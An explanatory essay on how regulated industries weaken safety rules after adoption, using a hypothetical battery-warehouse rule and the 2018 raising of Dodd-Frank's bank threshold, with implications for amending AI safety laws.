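# How regulated industries weaken safety rules after they are adopted, and what this means for AI safety laws

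## What counts as industry capture of a rule's revision?

A safety rule legally requires firms to limit a danger that their products or operations create for other people. Governments seldom leave such a rule as they first wrote it. Legislatures amend it, agencies postpone or reinterpret it, and particular firms win exemptions from parts of it. Some of these changes fix mistakes, while others weaken the protection because the regulated firms wanted it weaker. The second kind is usually called regulatory capture, which means that an industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

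Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a revision repairs a rule or reflects industry capture, since both may result in a shorter rule and lower costs. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because legislatures are writing safety laws while the technology is changing fast. Even a good AI law will need revising, and the firms it regulates are often the ones that know most about what needs to change.

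### The routes by which a rule can change

To illustrate the routes, suppose a fire in a warehouse full of grid batteries kills nine people. Four months later the legislature passes a statute, meaning a law made by the legislature itself. Failing batteries give off flammable gas before they burn, so the statute requires every operator with more than 20 megawatt-hours of batteries under one roof to install gas detectors and have an outside engineer inspect them regularly. The rule's threshold, the size above which it applies, is 20 megawatt-hours. In other fields the threshold may be based on revenue or, with AI, on the computing power used to train a model.

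The statute leaves the details to a safety agency. In the United States, the agency would normally settle them through notice and comment. It publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. Suppose the final rule specifies one type of detector and requires an inspection every six months. Inspectors then check the engineers' reports and fine operators who break the rule.

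The legislature can amend the statute, repeal it, or delay the date on which its duties begin. An amendment might, for instance, raise the threshold to 200 megawatt-hours. A delay does not change the wording of the duties, but while it lasts, it benefits a warehouse operator as much as a repeal would. The agency can also amend, repeal or delay its own rule, within the limits of the statute and usually after another round of notice and comment.

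An agency can also weaken a rule without changing its text. It may grant a waiver, which exempts a named firm or group of firms from a requirement that remains in the rule. It may reinterpret the rule, for example by announcing that a row of shipping containers is not "one roof", so that the rule no longer covers anyone who keeps batteries in containers. Or its inspectors may stop issuing fines.

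Another law can also override a rule. If the battery rule is a state rule, a federal law can displace it, either wholly or only where the state rule is weaker than the federal one. Lawyers call this preemption. Federal agencies can also override state laws. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes how two federal regulators, one for national banks and one for federal savings institutions, ruled during the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the lenders they supervised.

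All of these are revisions, because somebody has changed what the rule requires in practice. Regulatory arbitrage and policy drift are related but are not revisions. In regulatory arbitrage, a firm rearranges itself to get the laxest treatment, as when an operator splits a 30 megawatt-hour warehouse into two of 15. In policy drift, circumstances change while the text stays the same. For example, if a new kind of battery gives off a gas that the detector named in the rule cannot sense, the rule protects fewer people than before. An industry that wants the drift to continue only has to block the update.

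### What capture means

The modern literature starts with the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works "primarily for its benefit". Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, power over substitute and complementary products, and help in fixing prices. He expected every industry with enough political power to seek control of entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not let in a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they competed with the railroad by serving two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

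Stigler knew that some regulations hurt the industries they govern. He called these exceptional and thought the same theory could explain them. His article made the idea of regulatory capture famous, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

Later work identified more ways in which an industry gets what it wants. In *Regulatory Capture*, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2006) reviewed models in which officials hope for jobs in the industry, depend on it for information, or give in to pressure from it. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019), an International Monetary Fund working paper, draws on his review to define capture as excessive influence by banks that leads regulators, including legislatures, to act primarily in the industry's interest instead of the public's. It distinguishes capture from corruption,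 the abuse of public office for private gain, which often involves bribery or theft, so an official can be captured without breaking any law.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard, define capture more strictly, as the result or process by which regulation, "in law or application", consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". "In law or application" covers every route to a revision, from passing a new statute to failing to inspect. "Consistently or repeatedly" means that one lenient waiver does not make an agency captured, though that decision may itself be captured. The clause on intent and action is the largest departure from Stigler, who looked only at who gained.

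Capture on this account also comes in degrees. Weak capture reduces a rule's net benefit, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Stigler and his followers tended to see only the strong kind. At the end of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter report that newer evidence no longer supports such extreme diagnoses.

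### Weakening a rule, shutting out rivals, and ordinary lobbying

Stigler mostly described entry-barrier capture, in which established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. For example, big battery operators might press for a certificate so expensive that no newcomer could afford one. In corrosive capture, organized firms instead make a rule less strict, or less costly for themselves, than lawmakers intended or than would best serve the public interest. The big operators might get inspections spaced further apart or fines dropped.

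A single revision can do both. For example, a waiver for existing warehouses spares incumbents the cost of detectors, while newcomers still have to pay it in full.

Carpenter and Moss observe that much, if not most, of the talk about capture in recent decades has concerned corrosion. They suggest that one reason firms might find corrosion easier than creating entry barriers is that lower costs can please a whole industry, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others, which makes a common message harder to agree on. Critics of entry barriers often recommend deregulation, but when firms have already weakened a safety rule, removing the rest of it would give them what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss think that strong corrosive capture may instead call for replacing the whole framework with one that imposes the necessary constraints.

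In public debate about AI policy, too, large developers have often been accused of wanting licences that would shut out small ones. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mainly in the United States, held in January and February 2024. Nobody approached for an interview was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees instead feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and industry attempts to raise the computing thresholds in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Most did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. The interviews took place before the EU adopted its Act, so they record what well-placed people expected and provide little evidence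 about how later revisions went.

Lobbying is not the same as capture. Igan and Lambert describe lobbyists as supplying policy research, maintaining relationships with officials, drafting and amending bills, and helping agencies write complicated rules. Lobbying is legal in the United States, where the financial sector spent $7.4 billion on it between 1998 and 2016, including $1.2 billion by banks. These figures measure the sector's effort, but not how much any rule changed or in which direction.

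Some lobbying is useful to the public. A battery operator who tells the agency that the detector named in the rule fails in humid air is lobbying, and the agency benefits from the information. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where regulators lack technical knowledge they need. On their definition, capture requires both industry influence and bad policy.

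### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss turn their definition into a standard of proof. Whoever claims that an industry has captured a rule ought to supply:

1. a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning a stated account of what the public interest requires, definite enough for evidence or argument to show it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
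3. action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard is hard to meet, and its first requirement is harder than it looks because the public interest can be measured in different ways. One could use what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, or the costs and benefits used in welfare economics. Carpenter and Moss decline to choose. On the website ProMarket, Carpenter offers a more workable approach, which is to use the aims of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. Capture is then a departure from statutory intent in the industry's favour.

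That measure suits waivers, reinterpretations and lax enforcement, where the statute stays the same while the agency's conduct changes, but it suits amendments badly. An amended statute is the latest expression of what the legislature intends, so on this measure alone no amendment could count as capture. Carpenter and Moss partly accept this result. They think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to meet their definition than deregulation by an agency, since voters get repeated chances to judge legislators. Igan and Lambert, who do count captured legislatures, need another measure. Anyone who says that an industry captured the amendment of an AI law also needs one, and has to state what the law was for, in terms such as accidents prevented or costs imposed, and defend that account against the many people who wanted something else from it. The experts whom Wei and colleagues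 interviewed named 14 distinct goals for regulating general-purpose AI, although preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews.

The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* makes the same complaint about the whole field. Everyone condemns capture, but no index ranks American agencies by how captured they are, and people disagree about where it occurs. Those on the left, for example, see it in weak laws and lax enforcement.

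Accusers most often skip the third requirement, evidence of intent. Documents that show intent are hard to get, so accusers point to motive instead. But every regulated firm has a motive to seek rules that cost less to follow, so motive cannot distinguish captured agencies from others.

Intent is also not enough to show capture without a shift in policy. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that as the new railroad commission got older, it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that railroads captured the first national regulators. Carpenter and Moss read it more cautiously, as a forecast by one man with a stake in the outcome, and not as evidence of whether the commission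 proved him right.

An industry's gain from a revision is not enough to show capture. Stigler thought one should deduce the "truly intended effects" of a policy from its actual effects. But every regulation moves money from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll notes in a passage that Carpenter and Moss cite. Looking only at who benefits would therefore make every revision look like capture, with no way to tell which ones were.

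In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms, having paid to comply with American limits on cotton dust in mills, no longer pressed for changes. He inferred that they now liked the rule because it kept newcomers out. He may be right, but the rule could also have lasted because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public supported it. Carpenter and Moss want evidence that would distinguish these explanations. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, adds that when policy tracks an industry's wishes, officials may be representing constituents who work there, or giving reasonable weight to other features of the firms, or the industry and the public may happen to want the same thing.

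Carpenter and Moss consider airline regulation perhaps the nearest thing to a complete American case of capture, but even it falls short. Critics showed that the Civil Aeronautics Board served the airlines, but Carpenter and Moss judge that proof that the airlines' own efforts caused this is still elusive.

A standard this strict will miss some real capture. Its proponents admit this but accept it because they think false accusations are far more common. However, their judgement is about the scholarly literature, and it applies less well to a legislature deciding whether to trust a revision. Most information about industry influence is not public, so Wei and colleagues used interviews. A claim of capture that fails the third requirement should usually be treated as unproven rather than false.

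### Why a revision may be a correction

So far the original rule has served as a rough stand-in for the public interest. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, gives strong reasons not to trust it as one, at least in finance. *Regulating in the Dark* (Romano 2013) argues that the main US financial statutes are passed during a crisis or in its aftermath, before anyone has an informed understanding of what caused it, because the public wants action. In the longer version, *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she writes that Congress had massively expanded regulation over the preceding decade while "seemingly oblivious to the cost and consequences".

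Her *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that a crisis forces legislators to act with little information, so they adopt ready-made solutions that often fit the problem poorly. The law will have flaws in any case, because financial markets keep changing in ways nobody can foresee. Even a requirement that was right when adopted can become wrong as the economy and technology change. Yet once the law is in place, the checks and balances of American government make it hard to revise or repeal. She calls this pattern an "Iron Law" and its result a one-way ratchet.

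The same reasoning can be applied to the battery statute. The legislature acted four months after the fire, perhaps before investigators had established which component failed, and the agency hurriedly took its detector from a rule for coal mines. If the detector turns out to be the wrong one, a revision can depart from the rule and still serve the public interest, so the second requirement of the capture test is not met. The firms' lobbying would also be less suspicious, because they live with the detector every day and one would expect them to notice the fault first and complain loudest. Romano would expect many bad provisions to survive because revision is so hard, and on this view the real problem is that they are so rarely corrected.

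The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) summarizes her proposal for scheduled review as wider use of sunset provisions, under which a law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, together with a dedicated process for reviewing the law. The review would take place once the public and politicians are paying less attention to the issue and legislators can look at the evidence calmly.

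Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar argument about technology. He finds the same cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT, and argues that AI regulators have to write rules before the questions those rules address are settled. Rulemaking procedures have also grown so burdensome that agencies avoid updating their rules. Dickinson goes further than Romano: he would pass few AI-specific rules and rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, partly because he thinks the largest technology companies are likely to shape AI-specific rules to suit themselves. Those companies could presumably shape revisions to the rules as well.

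Romano's argument shows that we should expect some revisions of crisis laws to be corrections, but it cannot show that a particular revision is one. Legislators who do not understand a disaster may also require too little as easily as too much, so if revision were purely a matter of learning, we would expect it to tighten rules some of the time. A revision counts as a correction rather than capture if the people who made it had learned something about the danger that supports the change. Some people see Congress's 2018 decision to raise the size at which American banks face stricter supervision as a correction, and others see it as capture.

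### Two revisions of the battery rule

In the rule's second year, the agency stops requiring a particular type of detector and lets operators use any model that has sounded the alarm at a fixed concentration of gas in an independent test. The industry's action and intent are both clear, because the operators' trade association asked for the change, paid lobbyists to press for it, and expects it to cut members' equipment costs by a third.

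Meanwhile the agency has collected two years of records showing that the coal-mine detector gives so many false alarms in humid weather that night staff switch it off. In the tests, the newer models catch leaks sooner. If we take the public interest here to be finding gas before it ignites, at a bearable cost, the revision serves it. The claim of capture therefore fails on the second requirement, even though every firm in the industry wanted the change, worked for it and gained from it. That conclusion would have to change if later fires showed that bad detectors pass the independent test.

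A year later the association asks for inspections every two years instead of every six months. The agency's records show that one detector in ten fails within any half-year. If engineers replace the failed detectors they find and the failure rate is steady, about 5% of detectors are dead on average with six-monthly inspections, and about 18% with two-yearly ones. The members would save $40 million a year. The agency's economists estimate the expected cost of additional fires at $90 million, most of it borne by workers and neighbours.

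The association found the same failure rate in its own survey. Its board minutes record a decision to leave the survey out of its written comment, where it assures the agency that detectors "rarely fail". The agency adopts the two-year interval and cites the comment as its reason. The change fails under either standard, because it departs from the statute's purpose and its costs exceed its benefits. The industry intended the change, acted to bring it about, and visibly succeeded. The revision therefore meets all the requirements for corrosive capture.

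The verdict would be different if the legislature had halved the agency's budget for checking inspection reports, for reasons unrelated to batteries, and officials had drafted the two-year interval before the association wrote to them. The minutes would be just as damning, and the detectors would still have failed. But the association's efforts would have caused little of the change, so the case would not meet the third requirement for capture. The revision would still be a bad one, and the way to undo it would be to restore the budget, which restrictions on lobbying would not do.

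## Why might firms have more influence over amendments than over the original rule?

Suppose the battery operators had also fought the original statute and lost. Three years later, they got inspections moved from every six months to every two years. They had the same money both times, so something else must explain why they succeeded the second time. Scholars have suggested that public attention fades, that the public is harder to organize than an industry, that the coalition behind the law breaks up, that agencies change as they age, and that only the firms know what the rule costs.

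### Public attention and organized groups

In the best-known account of fading attention, *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that the American public's sense of crisis follows a regular cycle of excitement and boredom more than it follows real conditions. In his "issue-attention cycle", a problem exists for a while before the public notices it, becomes alarmed, and grows enthusiastic about solving it. Then people learn what a solution would cost, their interest declines, and attention stays low. Legislatures tend to pass safety laws while the public is alarmed, and firms can wait until interest has faded before they ask for amendments.

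Waning public attention helps firms only if that attention was limiting their influence, as the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues it does. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), a chapter of his book on company takeover rules in Europe and Japan, he concludes that firms have less power over an issue when people pay more attention to it. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he explains that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are watching, and that groups with little money create this impression by getting media coverage. When nobody is watching an issue, politicians often defer to committees of experts, many of whom firms appoint or employ.

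Culpepper's claim is about public attention, whatever the stage, so firms should have as much influence over an obscure original rule as over an obscure amendment. If an AI law comes up for amendment while AI is still front-page news, firms would not have the advantage of low public attention, though they might have others.

Attention may also stay higher than it was before the peak. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) used changes in US federal organizations as a sign of political attention, and counted 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, but in five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Downs had expected something like this. One reason is that the first wave of concern usually leaves behind an agency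 with staff, a budget and an interest in the issue. However, the count does not measure how strict the rules were, and a reorganization that weakened an agency would still count as activity.

Fading public attention matters more because firms are usually better organized than the public. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose the six-monthly inspections cost 20 operators $40 million a year and prevent $90 million a year in fire damage, spread over nine million people. Each operator would save $2 million a year without them, so it will gladly pay a lawyer to argue for the change. A member of the public would lose only $10 a year, and she has little reason to spend a week reading the proposal because her effort would not change the outcome.

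But there were just as few operators when the legislature passed the statute, so Olson's argument alone cannot explain why they would do better later. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a crisis encourages "political entrepreneurs" to take on the work of organizing the public themselves. Presumably they do it because an angry public will reward them. When the anger subsides, so does the reward, and the operators, who are better organized, regain their advantage.

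Organized interests can also oppose one another. The CME Group and the IntercontinentalExchange, two large companies in derivatives trading, both opposed the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, but once it passed they fought each other over its limits on trading positions. Culpepper describes something similar in Britain. Once the big banks knew that the government would impose structural reform, they stopped defending their common interests and each worried about its own structure. Culpepper thinks that governments can play divided firms off against one another.

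### New majorities and older agencies

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to several American reforms after Congress passed them. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a column about the book, reports that most of these reforms, but not all, were later eroded. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the majority behind a reform will not stay in power forever and that its successors may have very different priorities. He had picked reforms that served the general public and lacked powerful backers. Most safety rules are of this kind, but the book rests on only six case studies.

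A majority can try to bind its successors by writing procedures into the law that favour its own side. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), think this has limits, since later officials can repeal the law, cut its funding, or pass another law that makes it irrelevant. They cite Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that laws passed when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency were more likely to last in their original form. But party control does not guarantee that a law will last. George H. W. Bush was vice president when Congress closed many corporate tax loopholes in 1986, and as president he pushed for new ones.

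The break-up of a coalition favours firms mainly because of when strict laws pass, although in principle it could lead to stricter rules as easily as weaker ones. If a legislature adopts a strict rule only when it is unusually hostile to an industry, the next legislature will probably be less hostile even if the industry does nothing, because unusual conditions tend not to last. A new majority may also weaken a rule because it sincerely thinks the rule is bad, which is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

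In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), Marver Bernstein, another political scientist, described how the agency itself changes over a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A young agency has public support and a staff that wants to confront the industry. Its supporters then drift away, thinking they have won, and the agency deals more and more with the firms it regulates. It comes to value good relations with them, and in old age it mostly protects the existing order. In 1892, Richard Olney had told his railroad client to expect much the same.

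In Bernstein's account, agencies weaken because they lose outside support, so an agency that keeps its supporters need not decay. Age can also make an agency more resistant to change, because by the time somebody proposes changing a programme, its staff may be professionals who are highly mobilized to defend it (Peters and Hogwood). James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, found that the strictness of American reforms in banking and asset management between 2008 and 2018 varied between the two sectors and over time. He attributes this to regulators' reputations and their ideas about what financial regulation is for. Ageing and fading attention cannot easily explain why the two sectors diverged after the same crisis.

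### What only the firms know

When the legislature debated the battery statute, no operator had yet complied with it, so legislators could dismiss forecasts of its cost as scaremongering. Three years later, the operators have invoices, and an agency reviewing the rule can see precise figures for its costs. The agency has only a rough estimate of the benefits, because they consist of fires that did not happen. The firms can also choose which figures to hand over, as the trade association did when it left its own survey out of its comment.

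No single author proposed this mechanism, but several of the models that Dal Bó reviewed assume that officials need the industry's information. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, expects the people who bring such information to be former regulators, whose approach will be "friendly, helpful and well-informed". Culpepper adds that their expertise gives them influence only as long as politicians defer to it, and many populist politicians do not.

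The same imbalance can produce the honest corrections that Romano wants, since firms are often the first to notice a rule's faults. But an agency does not have to accept their claims without checking them. In the battery example, the agency could have checked the association's claim against its own records of detector failures.

### Coffee's Regulatory Sine Curve

Coffee combines fading attention and Olson's logic to describe a cycle in which regulation rises and falls, which he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". After a financial crisis, political entrepreneurs push a reform through the legislature. Agencies then implement the law with growing hesitation and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back.

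Coffee thinks this was predictable for Dodd-Frank, which was meant to limit systemic risk, the danger that one large bank's failure brings down others. He calls the prevention of systemic risk "a political orphan". The public does not understand financial regulation and may not see its own stake in it. People hated bailouts, but few people feel strongly about the exact size at which a bank should face closer supervision. The law also threatened entrenched practices such as large bonuses, so the industry had strong reasons to resist. It could argue that looser rules would make credit easier to get, which appeals to voters and politicians on both left and right. Even the groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, since less lending could mean fewer jobs.

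Coffee's clearest example is bonuses. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict pay that encouraged dangerous risks. In 2011 they proposed a rule whose main restrictions would have covered executives at large banks, with each bank's board deciding which other employees to include, but the industry resisted even this. Regulators circulated another version in 2016 but did not adopt it, and the Trump administration shelved the project. Coffee does not prove that lobbying caused each delay, but the record fits his account, and most of the delay occurred under the administration that had passed the law.

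Coffee's theory of the cycle is little help in predicting when a particular law will weaken, because the intervals it covers vary so much. He traces the cycle back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when the British Parliament banned joint-stock companies that had no royal charter. By his account, that ban lasted until the railways needed capital. The American securities laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched for about half a century, and Dodd-Frank for a few years at most. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash left more vivid villains than the 2008 crisis did, which may be right, but he is explaining the difference after the fact. The 1720 example is also awkward for the theory because, as he mentions in a footnote, the South Sea Company itself supported the ban to get rid of competitors.

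When Coffee wrote in 2018, Europe did not fit the curve. It did less than the United States to curb systemic risk after the crisis, but it had since rolled back far less. Coffee argues that this is because no single party can take control of the European Union, so lobbyists who win over one national leader have not won over the EU as a whole. He admits that the European cycle might just be slower.

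Coffee and Romano disagree about how long mistakes in financial laws last. Romano thinks American checks and balances make a financial statute very hard to revise, so its mistakes persist. Coffee agrees that rushed laws contain mistakes, but says these usually disappear quickly in the second half of the cycle, along with much that was worth keeping. They may both be right about different kinds of revision. Repealing a statute takes an act of Congress, but an agency can leave a rule unwritten without anybody's vote, as happened with Section 956, which stayed on the books but had no effect.

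### What repeated attempts do to a rule

A rule can also erode even if the firms' influence doesn't grow, because its defenders have to defeat every attempt to weaken it. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much this matters.

Suppose each attempt to weaken a rule has a 0.1 probability of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The rule then survives *n* attempts with probability 0.9^*n*. For ten attempts that is about 0.35, so the industry has roughly a two-in-three chance of weakening the rule at least once.

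Suppose the same industry had a 30% chance of defeating the original bill, but has only a 10% chance of weakening the rule each time it tries. After seven attempts, it is still more likely than not to have weakened the rule. The fact that rules tend to erode therefore does not show that firms have more influence over amendments, because they may just get more tries.

The model can also allow for recovery. Suppose that in any year firms have a 0.10 chance of weakening an intact rule, and that reformers have a 0.02 chance of restoring a weakened one. In the long run the two flows balance. If *p* is the probability that the rule is intact, then

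0.10 × *p* = 0.02 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 1/6. On average the rule stays intact for ten years and then stays weak for fifty.

The long-run result depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. If restoring the rule were as likely as weakening it, the rule would be intact half the time, whether both chances were 10% a year or 1%. The assumption that weakening is five times as likely as restoration therefore needs defending. The theories above give reasons to expect some imbalance in quiet times, but they don't establish its size.

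The 35% figure also depends on assuming that the attempts are independent. If half of all rules have defenders who never lose, and each attempt to loosen one of the other rules has a 20% chance of success, the average success rate is still 10%, but about 55% of rules survive ten attempts. Both calculations count every loosening as a loss, including the change of detector that made the battery rule work better.

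### Evidence against a growing advantage

In *After Dodd-Frank* (2016), Nicholas Ziegler and John Woolley found that small advocacy groups were more effective in the years after the law passed than theories of this kind predict. Coffee mentions one such group, Better Markets, founded after the 2008 crisis, but he thinks private groups lack the prestige and money to match the industry. If a few well-informed people can argue effectively against the industry in a technical dispute, then the size and wealth of each side matter less than Olson's argument suggests. Ziegler and Woolley published before Congress loosened the law in 2018, however, so the advocates may only have delayed the loosening.

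Firms that have paid to comply may also defend a rule. Viscusi thought this had happened with the American limits on cotton dust. An operator that has already bought detectors gains little if the requirement to have them is repealed, while a new competitor would save the whole cost. But this incentive protects only the parts of a rule that firms pay for once. Inspections cost money every year, so operators still have a reason to oppose them. Firms would probably accept equipment standards sooner than recurring duties such as tests, audits and reports.

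Some reforms create their own supporters. According to Brown University's summary of his book, Patashnik argues that reforms can survive the influence of special interests on Congress. The reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of groups and officials and created new political support. Patashnik and Zelizer give the example of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, whose beneficiaries came to feel strongly entitled to it, but they stress that such support is far from automatic. Safety rules are less likely than Medicare to attract it because their benefits are harder to see. Patients know that Medicare paid their hospital bills, but people who live near a warehouse can't tell which fires inspections prevented.

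A new disaster can bring back the public's attention. After a second fatal battery fire, the legislature might restore the six-monthly inspections within weeks. In the model, such a fire would raise the chance of restoration that year well above 2%. But this correction comes only after people have died. A rule that works also makes disasters rarer, so it may be easier to weaken than one that has visibly failed.

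### Comparing adoption with revision

To show that firms have more influence over amendments than over the original rule, a researcher would have to follow the same firms and the same provision through both stages. At each stage, she would record what the firms asked for, including unsuccessful requests, and measure how far the decision moved towards it. She would also need to separate out the requests that officials granted because the evidence supported them, since persuading officials with good evidence is not the kind of influence in dispute.

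Comparing firms' success rates on original laws and amendments could still mislead. A disaster often determines when the original law is passed, but firms can choose when to ask for an amendment, and they will tend to ask when they expect to win. This would raise their success rate on amendments even if their influence in any given political situation had stayed the same.

The best data on the two stages measure lobbying effort. Hye Young You's *Three Essays on Lobbying* (2014) matched 76,641 lobbying reports to 174 contested bills that began in the House of Representatives and became law between 2001 and 2010. Where the timing was clear, 44% of the lobbying came after Congress's final vote. The share was 37% when she counted all reports from the same quarter as the vote as coming before it. Spending per issue was about $50,000 before the vote and $51,000 after.

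Her explanation is that Congress leaves many details to agencies, which had at least 243 rules to write under Dodd-Frank alone. Some firms let others pay for lobbying on the bill, then lobby for their own interests in the details it left undecided. Lobbying clearly continues after the vote, but much of it probably concerned the first version of the agencies' rules, not later changes to them. She also did not measure how much the firms gained from their spending. No study appears to compare what the same firms won at adoption with what they won at revision.

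## How was Dodd-Frank's $50 billion bank threshold raised, and did it matter?

In 2010 Congress required stricter supervision of American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology start-ups with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in two days. Some politicians blamed the 2018 change, while others said it had made no difference. Who was right depends on which rules the bank had escaped and whether they would have changed what it did.

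### What the law required above $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, to write stricter standards for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report to Congress, *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*, lists the main ones. Stress tests checked whether a bank had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to survive a crisis. Banks also had to write "living wills" explaining how to wind them down, hold assets they could sell quickly if they lost funding, and employ a chief risk officer. About 38 banks, including the American arms of foreign banks, were above the threshold in September 2017.

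Regulators applied the strictest versions of the rules only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion of foreign exposure, meaning claims on borrowers abroad. Other banks above $50 billion got a lighter liquidity rule, which, according to Banking Exchange's *LCR shaking up bank deposits*, also started a year later. SVB's foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020, when its total assets were still far below $250 billion.

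Supporters of a higher threshold argued that $50 billion covered banks whose failure would not endanger anyone else. Many regional banks mostly took deposits and made loans, as small banks do. If part of the cost of compliance is the same for every covered bank, that part is largest relative to size for banks just above the threshold, so exempting them could save a lot of money and add little risk. However, economists do not agree on how to identify the dangerous banks. Size is an imperfect guide to how complex a bank is or how much others depend on it, but it is easy to measure and hard to dispute.

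### What Congress and the Fed changed

President Trump signed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act on 24 May 2018. It immediately exempted banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from the stricter standards, except the requirement to have a risk committee on the board. Banks with $100 billion to $250 billion still faced stress tests run by the Fed, but after a transition of up to 18 months, most of the other standards would apply to them only if the Fed chose to apply them. The standards remained automatic for banks above $250 billion and for a few banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The Congressional Research Service listed five banks in the lowest group and 20 in the middle one.

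The Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts what bills will cost the government, expected the higher threshold to make the failure of a large bank slightly more likely. It estimated that this increased risk and lost fees would together add $114 million to the deficit.

The Fed kept a lot of power over the middle group. Christopher Russo, then the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, notes in *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that the Fed could apply any prudential standard to a bank above $100 billion if it judged this appropriate for financial stability or the bank's own soundness. He is right about the Fed's powers, but the standards had applied to these banks automatically before the 2018 Act. Under the Act, the Fed had to make a case for each one, and a bank might challenge its decision in court.

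In 2019 the Fed issued its "tailoring" rules, which sorted large banks into four categories by size and other signs of risk. A bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets and none of the other signs went into Category IV, which had the lightest requirements. According to the regulation chapter of the Federal Reserve's later review of SVB, a Category IV bank took the Fed's stress test every two years instead of every year, and no longer had to run stress tests of its own. It checked its liquidity every quarter instead of every month. It was exempt from the standard liquidity ratio unless it had at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, in which case it had to meet only a reduced version.

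The banking agencies also rewrote their capital and liquidity rules to match these categories, so $10 billion of foreign exposure no longer brought a bank under the strictest versions. That test had come from the agencies' own rules, not the statute's $50 billion threshold. Congress had told the Fed to tailor its standards, but the agencies' own rule changes freed SVB from the full liquidity ratio, which later became the centre of the dispute.

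### Who asked for the change

Mike Crapo, the Republican who chaired the Senate banking committee, needed Democratic votes to reach the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. He worked with four Democrats, three of whom faced difficult elections in 2018, according to the Associated Press investigation *Army of lobbyists worked to water down bank rules that regulated SVB* (Slodysko and Sweet, 2023). One of the four, Jon Tester of Montana, had 32 meetings with bankers from his state. Supporters presented the bill as help for small community banks, but it also contained the higher threshold that midsize banks wanted. Cam Fine, who led the community banks' trade group at the time, said passing the bill had required a broad coalition that included midsize banks and Wall Street.

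Companies and trade groups that named the bill in their lobbying disclosures spent more than $400 million on lobbying in 2017 and 2018. That total probably includes lobbying on other matters, since Slodysko and Sweet put the cost of the campaign for the bill at only "tens of millions". Three of the four Democrats became the Senate's top recipients of banking money in the 2018 elections: Heidi Heitkamp received about $358,000, Tester $303,000 and Joe Donnelly $265,000. Slodysko and Sweet call the donations a reward for the senators' work on the bill, but a reward would not show that money changed anyone's vote.

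SVB had a direct interest in the bill because it had recently passed $50 billion in assets and would have come under the stricter standards after four consecutive quarters above that figure. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, lobbied Congress and the Fed to regulate banks of its size lightly. He met Tester less than a month after the Senate vote, and lobbyists from a firm SVB had hired gave $10,800 to Tester's campaign.

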